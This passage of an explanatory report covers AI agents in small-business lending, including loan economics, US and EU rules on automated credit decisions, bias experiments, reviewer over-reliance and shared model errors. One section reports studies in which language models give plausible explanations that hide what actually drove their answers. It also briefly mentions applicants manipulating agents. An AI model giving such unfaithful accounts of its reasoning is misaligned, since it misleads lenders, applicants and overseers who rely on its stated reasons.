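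Breakout's managers now see an opportunity in unclear cases, such as a firm whose sales have dropped for reasons that might be temporary. Its head of credit says in Taktile's *AI Field Notes* that automated decision trees had already removed much of the routine intake work. Suppose an analyst needs five hours at $80 an hour to investigate an unclear case, and one in three of these firms gets a loan. The lender then spends $1,200 on analysis for every loan it makes, so it loses money if a loan earns $1,000. If an agent reduced the analyst's time to one hour, the cost per loan would fall to $240, and the lender could afford to consider these firms. This may be the best argument for agents in small-business lending, but Taktile has not yet published results for this use.

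### More than 200 customers

Taktile said in September 2026 that it had more than 200 customers, and named Allianz, Mercury, Monzo and Faire. Tearsheet also names the Canadian broker Questrade and the Latin American fintechs Ualá and Kueski, but puts the total at over 150. Y Combinator had already put it at more than 200 institutions before the June round. These counts are too rough to show how fast the business is growing, and they don't separate customers that use agents from those that only run rules.

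Taktile's *The proof is in production* collects stories from 15 of the company's 200 customers. Taktile chose them, and a customer that gained nothing would be unlikely to agree to appear. Many of the businesses with measured results are also young. An old bank with several incompatible computer systems may find the same improvements much harder to achieve.

### Five minutes instead of 14 days

Wehmeyer told PYMNTS that speed is a larger advantage than cost savings, as in his example of the five-minute loan decision. He said many people "confuse AI transformation with cost savings".

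He has a point, because a restaurant with a broken freezer needs money this week, and its owner may well take the first reasonable offer. But most of Taktile's evidence, including its largest figure, the $90 million, is about the cost of work.

Breakout's underwriters used to need between one and four hours per decision, so much of a 14-day wait is probably spent in a queue or chasing missing documents. Faster analysis shortens the queue, which helped the unnamed company in the table, where simple applications had been stuck behind difficult ones. It doesn't get missing documents from borrowers any sooner. Most of that company's new customers now get started within 24 hours, which seems a more realistic goal than five minutes when a person has to approve the case.

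Faster decisions may also attract riskier borrowers, because a firm about to miss payroll values a quick answer more than a healthy firm does. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 loans a year, earns $3,000 on each good one and loses $30,000 on each bad one. If 3% go bad, its profit is $2.01 million. If faster answers bring in 10% more loans of the same quality, profit rises to $2.21 million. But if 4% of the larger total go bad, profit falls to $1.85 million, which is less than the lender made before it sped up.

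By October, Taktile chief executive Wehmeyer was describing speed as a temporary advantage. He said at the launch of Taktile Insights that once AI makes speed "a given", institutions will compete on how quickly they learn from their decisions. In lending, the time borrowers take to default limits how fast institutions can learn.

### How long loans take to go bad

Banks commonly treat a loan as in default once a payment is 90 days late. If a firm borrows on July 1 and misses its first payment on August 1, the default appears only at the end of October. Many struggling firms keep paying for a year or more before they fail. A lender that started using the December 2025 models in January 2026 had at most 11 months of results by early December, on loans that may run for five years.

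An 11% fall in late payments at a company called Isaac is the only credit result among the headline figures in Taktile's customer stories. Taktile attributes the fall to better ways of collecting what customers owe. The improvement is worthwhile, but it isn't evidence that a lender chose its borrowers better.

A fast-growing lender can also look safer than it is. Suppose 6% of its loans default, all in the second year after they are made. The lender makes 1,000 loans in its first year and, with faster software, 3,000 in its second. At the end of the second year, 60 of its 4,000 loans have defaulted, so it can truthfully report a default rate of 1.5%.

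To show that its faster lending was also sound, a bank would need to publish results by vintage, meaning the quarter in which it made the loans. For each vintage, it should report the share in default after 6, 12, 24 and 36 months, and the money lost after recoveries. It should separate automatic approvals from human ones and compare loans of similar size and risk, since the automatic group will usually contain the easier cases. It should also give its approval rate, because a lender can reduce defaults by refusing more people, and count any loans whose terms it extended to keep them out of default.

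An A/B test of the old and new processes would make the comparison much stronger. Cobalt Intelligence also advises lenders to demand results from a "stressed vintage", loans that have been through an economic downturn. Taktile's agents are too new to have a record through a full downturn. In the first half of 2027, a bank could publish 12-month results for its early 2026 loans. Those results would reveal the worst mistakes, but a five-year loan made in January 2026 runs until 2031.

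## What does the law require when an agent decides?

No federal law in the United States forbids a bank from letting an agent approve or refuse a business loan without human involvement. But the bank must be able to give a refused applicant the true reasons, and it stays responsible for mistakes even if another company built the agent. European Union law is stricter, but mainly for loans to individuals. Sole traders count as individuals and limited companies don't, even if their businesses are identical.

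### Reasons for a refusal

The main American law here is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974, which bans discrimination in lending and whose detailed rules are in Regulation B. A lender that refuses an application must give its specific, principal reasons, either automatically or when the applicant asks. Those reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered. Neither "You did not meet our internal standards" nor "your score was too low" is enough. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

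ECOA covers business as well as consumer credit, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. But businesses get weaker rights, especially if their yearly revenue is above $1 million.

| Applicant | News of the refusal | Reasons | How long the lender must keep records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | In writing, within 30 days of a complete application | In the notice, or on request if the notice explains that right | 25 months |
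| Business with revenue of $1 million or less | Orally or in writing, within 30 days | As for a consumer, but the lender can explain the right to ask when the business applies | 12 months |
| Business with revenue above $1 million | Orally or in writing, within a reasonable time | In writing, if the business asks in writing within 60 days | 60 days, or 12 months if the business asks for reasons |

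The bakery in the earlier example had sales of exactly $1,000,000, so it just qualifies for the stronger protection. If the agent that spreads its accounts misread that figure as $1,010,000, the lender might send the wrong notice. Sending written reasons to every refused business would be simpler, and it costs almost nothing once software drafts the letter.

If a bank refuses a sole trader partly because of a personal credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires a notice that names the credit bureau.

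### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, published two circulars, in 2022 and 2023, on how these duties apply to complex algorithms. It withdrew both on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The law firm Krieg DeVault quotes the 2022 circular's warning that lenders couldn't excuse a missing explanation by saying their technology was too complicated to understand.

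Lenders still have this duty even though the advice was withdrawn, and Regulation B does not exempt a lender whose software is opaque. NCLC (2025) explains how borrowers' lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) went further and amended how Regulation B treats "disparate impact" from July 21, 2026. The regulation had long recognized that a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it harms a protected group, even unintentionally. For example, a rule against lending to firms less than five years old might exclude many businesses owned by recent immigrants. The bureau now holds that ECOA doesn't cover disparate impact at all, and it will no longer use statistical analyses to look for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026).

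That may not last, because the National Fair Housing Alliance and others have sued. The legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments will continue into January 2027. The rule is in force for now because the plaintiffs didn't ask the court to suspend it. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the law. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, judges no longer have to defer to an agency on what an ambiguous law means.

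A lender would therefore be unwise to stop testing its agents for unequal results. Applicants generally have five years to sue under ECOA, so a court that later rejected the bureau's reading could hear claims about loans refused today.

Treating applicants differently because of their national origin is also still illegal. In the mortgage test, general-purpose models showed a bias toward asking more questions of people with foreign names. If a lender's agent did the same, the lender couldn't safely call that a neutral practice. Courts haven't settled how to look for intent in a language model.

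Outsiders will have little data on this for some time. Section 1071 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, requires lenders to report on their small-business applications, which would make it easier to compare refusal rates between groups. The CFPB has narrowed its rule implementing the section and set a compliance date of January 1, 2028.

### Model risk management after SR 11-7

Model risk management is the testing, documentation and monitoring that supervisors expect for models used in decisions. For 15 years, the standard American text was SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it in April 2011, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. Under SR 11-7, regulators expected banks to check a model's design, monitor its performance and compare its predictions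 with what happened. They also expected "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the model's developers and have the power to get the model changed.

On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also called SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps the basic methods, but the agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They won't criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or violations of law.

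A footnote in the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Taktile Labs' research agenda still cites SR 11-7 as an example of an existing framework that AI agents challenge.

The guidance directly covers only one of the six steps in the bakery's loan flow, the fifth, where a statistical model estimates the chance of default. It excludes the agent that spreads the accounts. The coverage formula and the hard limits don't count as models, because the definition leaves out simple arithmetic and fixed rules.

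A large bank still has a good reason to test the agent. The guidance treats the quality of a model's inputs as part of the model's risk, and the statistical model uses figures the agent produced. Properly validating the fifth step therefore requires checking how often the second one is wrong.

The OCC's own bulletin on the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit scoring and the agencies' 2021 statement on models for anti-money-laundering work. It announced a planned request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. An opinion article written soon afterwards in *American Banker*, "Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered," complained that bankers had to work out the controls for agents themselves.

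### What examiners now look for

The OCC partly filled this gap on November 4, 2026, with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners evaluate AI in a bank's ordinary business. An executive order requires the term "super intelligence" for what agencies used to call artificial intelligence, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026).

The OCC's framework creates no new requirements, and the agency doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it, but it is the best available guide to what an examiner may ask about an agent. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors for judging a use of AI: the consequences of its decisions, whether they can be reversed, the impact on customers or finances, the AI's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, how explainable the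 AI is, and where it came from. Examiners can use these factors to place each use in one of four tiers, which range from Tier 4, for tools under human control that expose no customer or financial data, to Tier 1, for systems with significant autonomy that could affect customers or the bank's finances.

The same agent can therefore change tiers even if its software stays the same. An agent that spreads accounts for an analyst to check would probably rank fairly low. In the bakery's flow, nobody checks the figures before the loan is approved or declined, so an examiner could reasonably rank the whole flow near the top. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists real-time credit decisions among the uses likely to get closer attention.

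Adding a human reviewer doesn't automatically solve the problem. Greenberg Traurig reports that reviewers need the expertise, information, time and authority to reject or stop an action, and that large volumes of approvals can make the review ineffective. An analyst who had to approve 200 agent-written credit memos in an eight-hour day would have 2.4 minutes for each, which is too little to compare the figures with the accounts.

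Testing an agent once before launch may not be enough either, since its answers vary and its supplier can change the underlying model. The repeated tests that KYBench recommends therefore seem like sensible preparation for an examination as well as good engineering.

The OCC's framework doesn't apply to state-chartered banks, but their supervisors have a similar one. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that the state regulators' umbrella group had published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, including many of the smaller ones that Taktile hopes to win as customers. A lender without a bank charter may face neither kind of examination, but ECOA still applies to it in full.

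### Two identical bakeries in Europe

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest ordinary duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI that evaluates the creditworthiness of individuals rather than companies, and AI that assesses individuals' risk or sets their prices for life and health insurance. The duties include risk management, technical documentation, automatic logging and effective human oversight.

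The credit category has an exception for AI that detects financial fraud. A bank could use an agent to look for forged bank statements under that exception, but the category would apply if the same agent also judged whether the applicant can repay. Home insurance isn't on the list, so the list wouldn't cover an agent that decided the tornado claim.

When a bakery in Munich asks for a €150,000 loan, its legal form can affect whether the agent assessing it is high-risk. A limited company isn't a natural person, so an agent that assesses only the company is outside the credit category. A sole trader is a natural person, so the same agent can be high-risk even if the two bakeries' accounts are identical. If the company's owner guarantees the loan and the agent also checks the owner's finances, the answer is less clear.

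American law makes no such distinction. Both bakeries would be business applicants under Regulation B, and their rights would depend on their revenue.

The bank's choice of design can also affect whether an agent is exempt. The AI Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, which might cover an agent that copies accounts into a table. But the exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people, and analyzing a sole trader's finances could easily count as profiling. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on classification, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

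None of these high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amendment in force since July 27 moved the date to December 2, 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the delay covers credit assessment. The technical standards and official guidelines that companies need weren't ready, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by the law firm Cobalt.

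A system already on the market before the deadline generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendment clarified the scope of this grace period. Taktile's customers will want better models every few months, so it matters to Taktile whether replacing the language model counts as a significant change.

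### When the score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing a loan is one of the regulation's examples. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

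In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for a bank to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off every refusal. The case concerned SCHUFA, the German credit bureau, which argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The same reasoning could apply to an agent. If it recommends refusing the sole trader's loan and the analyst nearly always agrees, a court may treat the recommendation as the decision. An agent that only supplies a sales figure is less like the SCHUFA case, because the figure isn't a judgement about whether the sole trader will repay.

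A bakery set up as a company has no rights under Article 22 because the GDPR protects people, not companies. Much of the lending Taktile wants to automate therefore falls outside both Article 22 and the AI Act's credit category.

Britain has no general AI law, and it has relaxed its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, firms can generally automate significant decisions unless those decisions rely on especially sensitive data, such as health records. Firms must tell people about the decision and let them challenge it and ask for a human to intervene. The Bank of England's model risk principles apply to banks that use their own models to calculate capital. Their definition of a model is broader than the one in the new American guidance and could include a language model.

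### Who answers for a mistake?

The bank usually answers to the customer and the regulator, even if the mistake began elsewhere. Suppose a model from OpenAI misreads a balance sheet, Taktile's agent passes on the figure, and the bank refuses the loan under its own rule. The bank made the credit decision, so it owes the applicant accurate reasons. Greenberg Traurig notes that the OCC's position extends to "fourth parties", companies that have no contract with the bank but whose AI is part of a vendor's product.

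The bank can then try to recover its loss from Taktile, and Taktile from the model's developer. Whether either succeeds depends mostly on their contracts. PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* summarizes advice from the law firm Polsinelli, which recommends terms on notice of material changes, audit rights, cooperation with investigations, and liability for errors that harm customers.

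Liability limits could matter more than any of these. Suppose a supplier's faulty update leads to bad loans that cost a bank $3 million, but the contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees of $200,000. The bank would bear $2.8 million of the loss even if the supplier admitted fault. Insurance may not cover that amount, because standard policies leave significant gaps for generative AI, according to the American Banker article.

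The AI Act will divide the duties more explicitly. Taktile would probably be the "provider" of a high-risk credit agent that it sells under its own name, responsible for the agent's design and documentation. The bank would be the "deployer", which has to use the agent as instructed, monitor it and assign competent people to oversee it. A bank that builds its own agent on Taktile's platform could become the provider itself, so banks that combine agents may take on the provider's duties too.

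These duties don't guarantee compensation. The EU's new product liability rules cover software from December 9, 2026, but they deal with injury, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial losses such as a wrongly refused loan.

### One refused loan

Consider the American bakery again, in the version where its coverage came out at 1.2 and the rule declined the loan.

This refusal is easy to explain. The lender can write that the bakery's cash earnings were too low to cover its existing debts and the new loan. It knows this is the true reason because the flow stopped at that rule. The lender must keep the application, the information it used, and the notice for 12 months.

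Now suppose the agent misreads the sales as $100,000 instead of $1,000,000. The application fails the coverage rule again, and the lender sends the same letter. The letter states the factor the lender used, but the sales figure behind it was wrong. The owner may suspect a mistake but can't see where it is, because Regulation B doesn't require the lender to disclose the figure.

A careful lender would put the number in the letter anyway: "We calculated your yearly sales as $100,000." The owner, who knows the accounts best, would spot the error at once, giving the lender a free way to check its agent's work.

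The lender should also keep more than the legal minimum. To reconstruct a decision, it would need the documents as the agent received them, the agent's instructions, the version of the language model, every tool result, the output and any human changes. It can't rely on running the agent again, because the answer may vary and the old model may no longer be available. *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, in the National Law Review, says banks should consider keeping records sufficient to reconstruct significant AI actions. An applicant has five years to sue, so keeping the records that long seems sensible.

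### Can an agent explain its own decision?

The hardest case is when the agent makes the judgement. Suppose it reads the bakery's accounts and recommends refusal, giving as its reason that one café chain buys 60% of the bread. That reason is specific, relevant and easy to put in a letter, but it might not be what led the agent to recommend refusal.

A language model writes its explanation in the same way as any other text, and the explanation can leave out what influenced the answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) showed this by giving models sample multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic,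 2025) tested models on questions with hints added. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time.

Both studies tested models that are now old, and neither involved loans. Newer models may give more accurate explanations, but a lender can't assume so, because Regulation B requires it to give the actual reasons for its decision. A persuasive but false reason would violate the rule while appearing to comply.

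Lenders have faced a milder version of this problem with statistical models, for which they use separate techniques to estimate which inputs lowered a score. *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026), from the research organization FinRegLab, discusses the need to validate these techniques in the context where a lender uses them. Lenders should scrutinize an agent's explanation at least as closely.

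One test is to change the supposed reason and run the case again. The lender could edit the bakery's file so that no customer buys more than 10% of its bread, leave everything else alone, and run the agent 20 times on each version. If it refuses the loan about as often with both, the café chain wasn't the main reason. If refusals fall from 19 to 2, it probably was. In a 2025 case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people affected by automated credit assessments are entitled to an explanation of the procedure actually used. The court said it might be enough to describe how different data would have changed the result, which is similar to what this test shows.

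Avoiding the problem is much easier. The agent could report that one customer accounts for 60% of sales, and a rule could refuse any firm above 50%. The reason would then come from the rule, and the lender would only have to check the agent's figure. This is a strong legal argument for the mixture of agents and rules that Taktile recommends, and against letting an agent make the final credit decision.

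### Are regulators setting the pace?

Bank supervisors in the United States have mostly been removing obstacles in 2026. That doesn't fit well with what Wehmeyer told PYMNTS, which was that the technology for agent-first banking will be there and the question is "when is the regulator going to be ready for it?"

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in May that she expected other risk-management practices to "support adoption" of generative and agentic AI, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC says it doesn't want to deter banks from using new tools and has asked how its technology examinations can distinguish unsafe adoption from controlled experiments.

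The agencies have also proposed looser guidance on suppliers. They believe the current 2023 text discouraged banks from working with newer companies by implying that these companies were riskier, according to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance*. The change could directly help a six-year-old company like Taktile. The 2023 text still applies, since the agencies extended the comment period in November.

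American supervisors are scrutinizing AI more closely and want to know whether banks can audit agents' decisions, keep people involved in important ones and shut the systems down, according to *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in the Khaleej Times. Much of this scrutiny concerns cybersecurity, but a bank with these controls could use them for lending too.

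Wehmeyer has a better case in Europe, where Article 22 of the GDPR limits automated decisions about individuals and the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect. Even there, these rules don't cover most loans to companies.

Vague expectations can also slow a bank down. A compliance officer may prefer a strict rule to guidance that excludes agents and a framework that isn't binding, because with a strict rule the officer at least knows when the work is finished. But a regulator can't supply the missing evidence on how often agents are confidently wrong. The bank bears the loss and the legal responsibility for those errors, so it would have good reason to wait for that evidence even if every supervisor approved the use of agents.

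## How can agents' decisions go wrong?

A bank can find a misread sales figure by rechecking one file, but other failures show up only across many files. An agent may treat one group of applicants worse than another, the staff who check its work may stop looking closely, and several lenders may make the same mistake about the same borrower. Applicants may also try to deceive the agent. Of these problems, researchers have studied unequal treatment in lending most thoroughly. Their results have become more reassuring since 2024, at least on whether models approve equally qualified people at the same rate.

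### What the 2024 models did with race

Language models learn from human-written text, so they pick up associations between social groups and money. Developers then train the models not to discriminate, but this training can fail or overcorrect. To measure the result, researchers give a model the same loan application several times, changing only the applicant's social group.

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment run in April 2024 with 1,000 real American mortgage applications. The researchers made six versions of each, combining two races with three credit scores, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. The model approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical white applicants and suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher.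 Lowering a white applicant's credit score by about 120 points would have reduced the approval rate by the same amount. All eight models in the study, from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants.

A lender would rarely tell an agent an applicant's race. When names were the only clue to race, the gaps shrank to 1.3 points in approvals and 0.10 points in interest. When race was still stated, adding "You should use no bias in making this decision" to each question removed the approval gap and cut the interest gap to 0.14 points. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) found large gaps in open models from July 2024. They suspect, however, that instructions to avoid bias can hide it without removing it.

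### What newer models do

Four experiments used newer models. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 2,500 invented loan applications, looking for influences on their decisions that the models rarely mentioned in their written reasoning. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), by two Bank of England researchers writing in their own names, tested Google's small Gemma 3 model on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 12 credit files, each shown under 40 names. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) had 18 models score an application for a $10,000 loan.

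| Experiment | How the model learned the applicant's group | Result in lending |
|---|---|---|
| Arcuschin and colleagues | Details added to the application or removed from it | Five of seven models approved women 1.5 to 2.8 points more often; Claude Sonnet 4 favored ethnic minorities by up to 6.0 points |
| Tripathy and Buckmann | Name | Approval rates of 27.27% for white names and 27.13% for Black names, a difference well within chance |
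| Vohra and Ravikiran | Name | No gap survived a correction for the number of comparisons |
| Chupilkin | Stated outright | Black applicants scored 0.94 points higher out of 100, and women 0.53 points higher |

The gaps are mostly smaller than in 2024, and several have reversed. The direction of racial bias also reversed between older and newer models in the hiring experiments of Gao, Jiang and Yan's *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), which tested up to 14 models on 24,024 pairs of résumés each.

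Agents are still biased if they favour groups that usually face discrimination. In Chupilkin's experiment, white men without degrees scored lowest, 2.94 points below Black women with degrees, although their finances were identical. A gap of that size would change the outcome only for applicants near the lender's cut-off. Claude Sonnet 5, however, gave Black applicants lower credit scores than white ones, so a bank can't assume that the average result across models applies to the one it has bought.

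Arcuschin and colleagues found another problem that a test of names would miss. Three of their models approved applicants with good English 2.1 to 4.8 percentage points more often, and two favored a formal tone by 3.3 and 4.4 points. This could easily affect a baker who writes the loan application in a second language. Reading the models' reasoning did not help to spot such influences. Given two applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, Claude Sonnet 4 called the debt ratio an insurmountable concern in one and treated good credit as outweighing the same ratio in the other.

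### Telling bias from noise

A language model can give different answers to the same application, so some apparent bias is chance. *MASCA* (2025) describes a team of agents that assesses credit. When the researchers switched only the applicant's gender, 14 of the team's 115 decisions changed. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many decisions would have changed if the agents had assessed the same files again.

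Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) corrected a similar mistake in *AgentFairBench*. In an earlier draft, they compared the spread of scores across six groups with the difference between two repeated runs, and concluded that the model was biased. But even without bias, the highest and lowest of six random scores are on average about 2.25 times as far apart as two random scores. With a proper comparison, none of their lending results held up. They did find a small effect in hiring, where names that suggested white men scored lowest.

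Vohra and Ravikiran found that the order of applications mattered about as much as any group difference. When a model ranked four applicants, the one listed first gained about a tenth of a place. A lender can avoid this by having the agent assess each application separately.

### Are people fairer?

*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) used confidential application data to study real decisions. Measurable risk factors, such as credit scores, explained most of the difference in refusal rates between minority and white applicants. A gap of 1 to 2 percentage points remained, and risk factors the researchers couldn't observe explained at least part of it.

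The 2024 models were much worse than human lenders when the models were given an applicant's race, and roughly comparable when given only a name. The newer models look no worse than people on this one decision, although a controlled experiment and a study of real lending don't measure quite the same thing.

Older forms of automation have a mixed record on fairness. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* links automated underwriting to smaller racial gaps in access to loans but slightly larger gaps in what they cost. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) audited a real online lender whose pricing algorithm was neutral on its face, and found that women paid higher interest than men of the same true risk, while Black borrowers paid less than other groups. Replacing an agent with a statistical model therefore doesn't guarantee fair decisions.

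These experiments mostly test how models approve, score or rank applicants. Many agents do other work, and models can be biased in that work too, as they were with non-English names in the mortgage test. A bank should test its agent for bias on the job it will do.

It should also repeat the test after every change to the model or its instructions. Tripathy and Buckmann found that Gemma 3 still carried information about race internally when its decisions were equal, and that such changes could make the decisions unequal again.

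### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. An analyst makes an error of commission by approving a loan because the agent misclassified a debt, and an error of omission by never looking for a second lawsuit because the agent listed only one.

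When errors are rare, reviewers are more likely to approve an agent's work without checking it. Suppose an agent writes 100 credit memos a day and two contain a serious mistake. A reviewer who approves all of them unread will be right 98% of the time and finish early. The bank can't tell this reviewer from a careful one by how often each agrees with the agent.

In a 2023 experiment summarized in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. The researchers had made the suggestions wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct readings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

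The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels. They were less likely to fix a wrong label when fixing it took extra work, or when they already thought well of AI. A bank creates the same conditions if its reviewers can approve with one click but must write an explanation to reject.

### How strong is the effect among experts?

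These experiments probably exaggerate the problem for banks. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed 13 studies, nine of which found automation bias. Many of those nine used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. The effect was weak or absent when experts did work that resembled their own jobs.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) partly supports this view. Medical experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI system's estimate. Of 560 assessments, wrong advice led experts to change a correct judgement in 38, or about 7%, and good advice led them to correct a wrong one in 29. Time pressure didn't make the harmful changes more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

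People can also trust a machine too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. This is partly reassuring for a bank, because wary reviewers are less likely to approve an agent's mistakes, but they can also add mistakes by overruling correct decisions. If an agent makes 200 mistakes in 10,000 cases and reviewers catch half, 100 remain. If the reviewers also wrongly overrule 2% of the 9,800 correct decisions, they add 196 mistakes, for a total of 296, compared with 200 without any review.

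None of these experiments had loan officers look for one or two errors in every hundred files, so the size of the effect in lending is uncertain. I wouldn't treat the radiologists' results as a forecast, since nearly a third of the AI suggestions they received were wrong and a bank would never deploy an agent that bad. But reviewers who see far fewer errors also get fewer reminders to be careful.

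The most promising remedy is to have reviewers decide before they see the agent's answer, which *Trusting the Tool* lists among the measures that reduce over-reliance. This doesn't eliminate over-reliance, as the pathology result shows, and it gives up much of the time the agent saves, so a bank might use it only for large loans or a random sample. Explanations are less dependable because they can increase over-reliance, though they reduce it when checking the answer is much easier than working it out. A credit memo that links each figure to the page it came from is therefore probably safer than one that is merely persuasive. Confidence routing may also help, because reviewers see fewer easy cases and more that deserve suspicion.

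### When lenders make the same mistake

A firm that one lender wrongly refuses can usually try another, but this helps only if the second lender doesn't make the same mistake. If both use the same language model, they may misread the firm's accounts in the same way. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy.

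Suppose 1,000 sound firms each apply to three lenders, and each lender wrongly refuses 10% of them. This error rate is the same in all three rows of the table, but the overlap between the lenders' mistakes changes.

| Overlap between the lenders' mistakes | Sound firms refused by all three |
|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 1 |
| After one wrong refusal, each further lender has a 50% chance of repeating it | 25 |
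| Complete | 100 |

Using different models gives limited protection against shared errors, because the models learn from similar data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers' preferences had been random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews (0.75 to the power of 20). When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants may have been weak and rightly rejected everywhere, so the 20% isn't a count of mistakes.

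The problem looks milder in real hiring data. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) studied employers that all bought screening models from one supplier, pymetrics. Among people who made four applications, 10% failed all four. But very few applicants were screened by exactly the same model at two employers, so the study is weak evidence about a market where everyone uses one model.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether a common algorithm raises the risk of exclusion at all. The answer depends partly on accuracy. If a shared model wrongly refused only 2% of sound firms, 20 of the 1,000 would be shut out however many lenders they tried. If three independent lenders each wrongly refused 10%, 100 firms would be refused by the first lender, 10 by the first two and one by all three. The shared model is therefore better for an owner who applies once, but worse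 for one who keeps trying. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) addresses the second case, in which applying elsewhere protects an owner less than it appears to.

Lenders also differ in their rules, so two banks that receive the same wrong coverage figure for a bakery may still reach different decisions if one requires 1.25 and the other 1.1. Shared errors are most dangerous when the agent makes the final decision, or when a mistake is large enough to make the borrower fail every lender's rule.

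The same arithmetic applies to fraud. Suppose ten lenders each miss 10% of forged applications, and a fraudster sends the same forgery to all ten. On average, one lender pays out whether or not their mistakes overlap. If their mistakes are independent, about nine lenders spot the forgery and could warn the tenth. If they all make the same mistakes, there is a one-in-ten chance that all ten pay and nobody notices. AI models also differ in how well they resist manipulated applications. Taktile Labs has tested this on 16 models in a benchmark called PIBench.

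### What financial authorities have said

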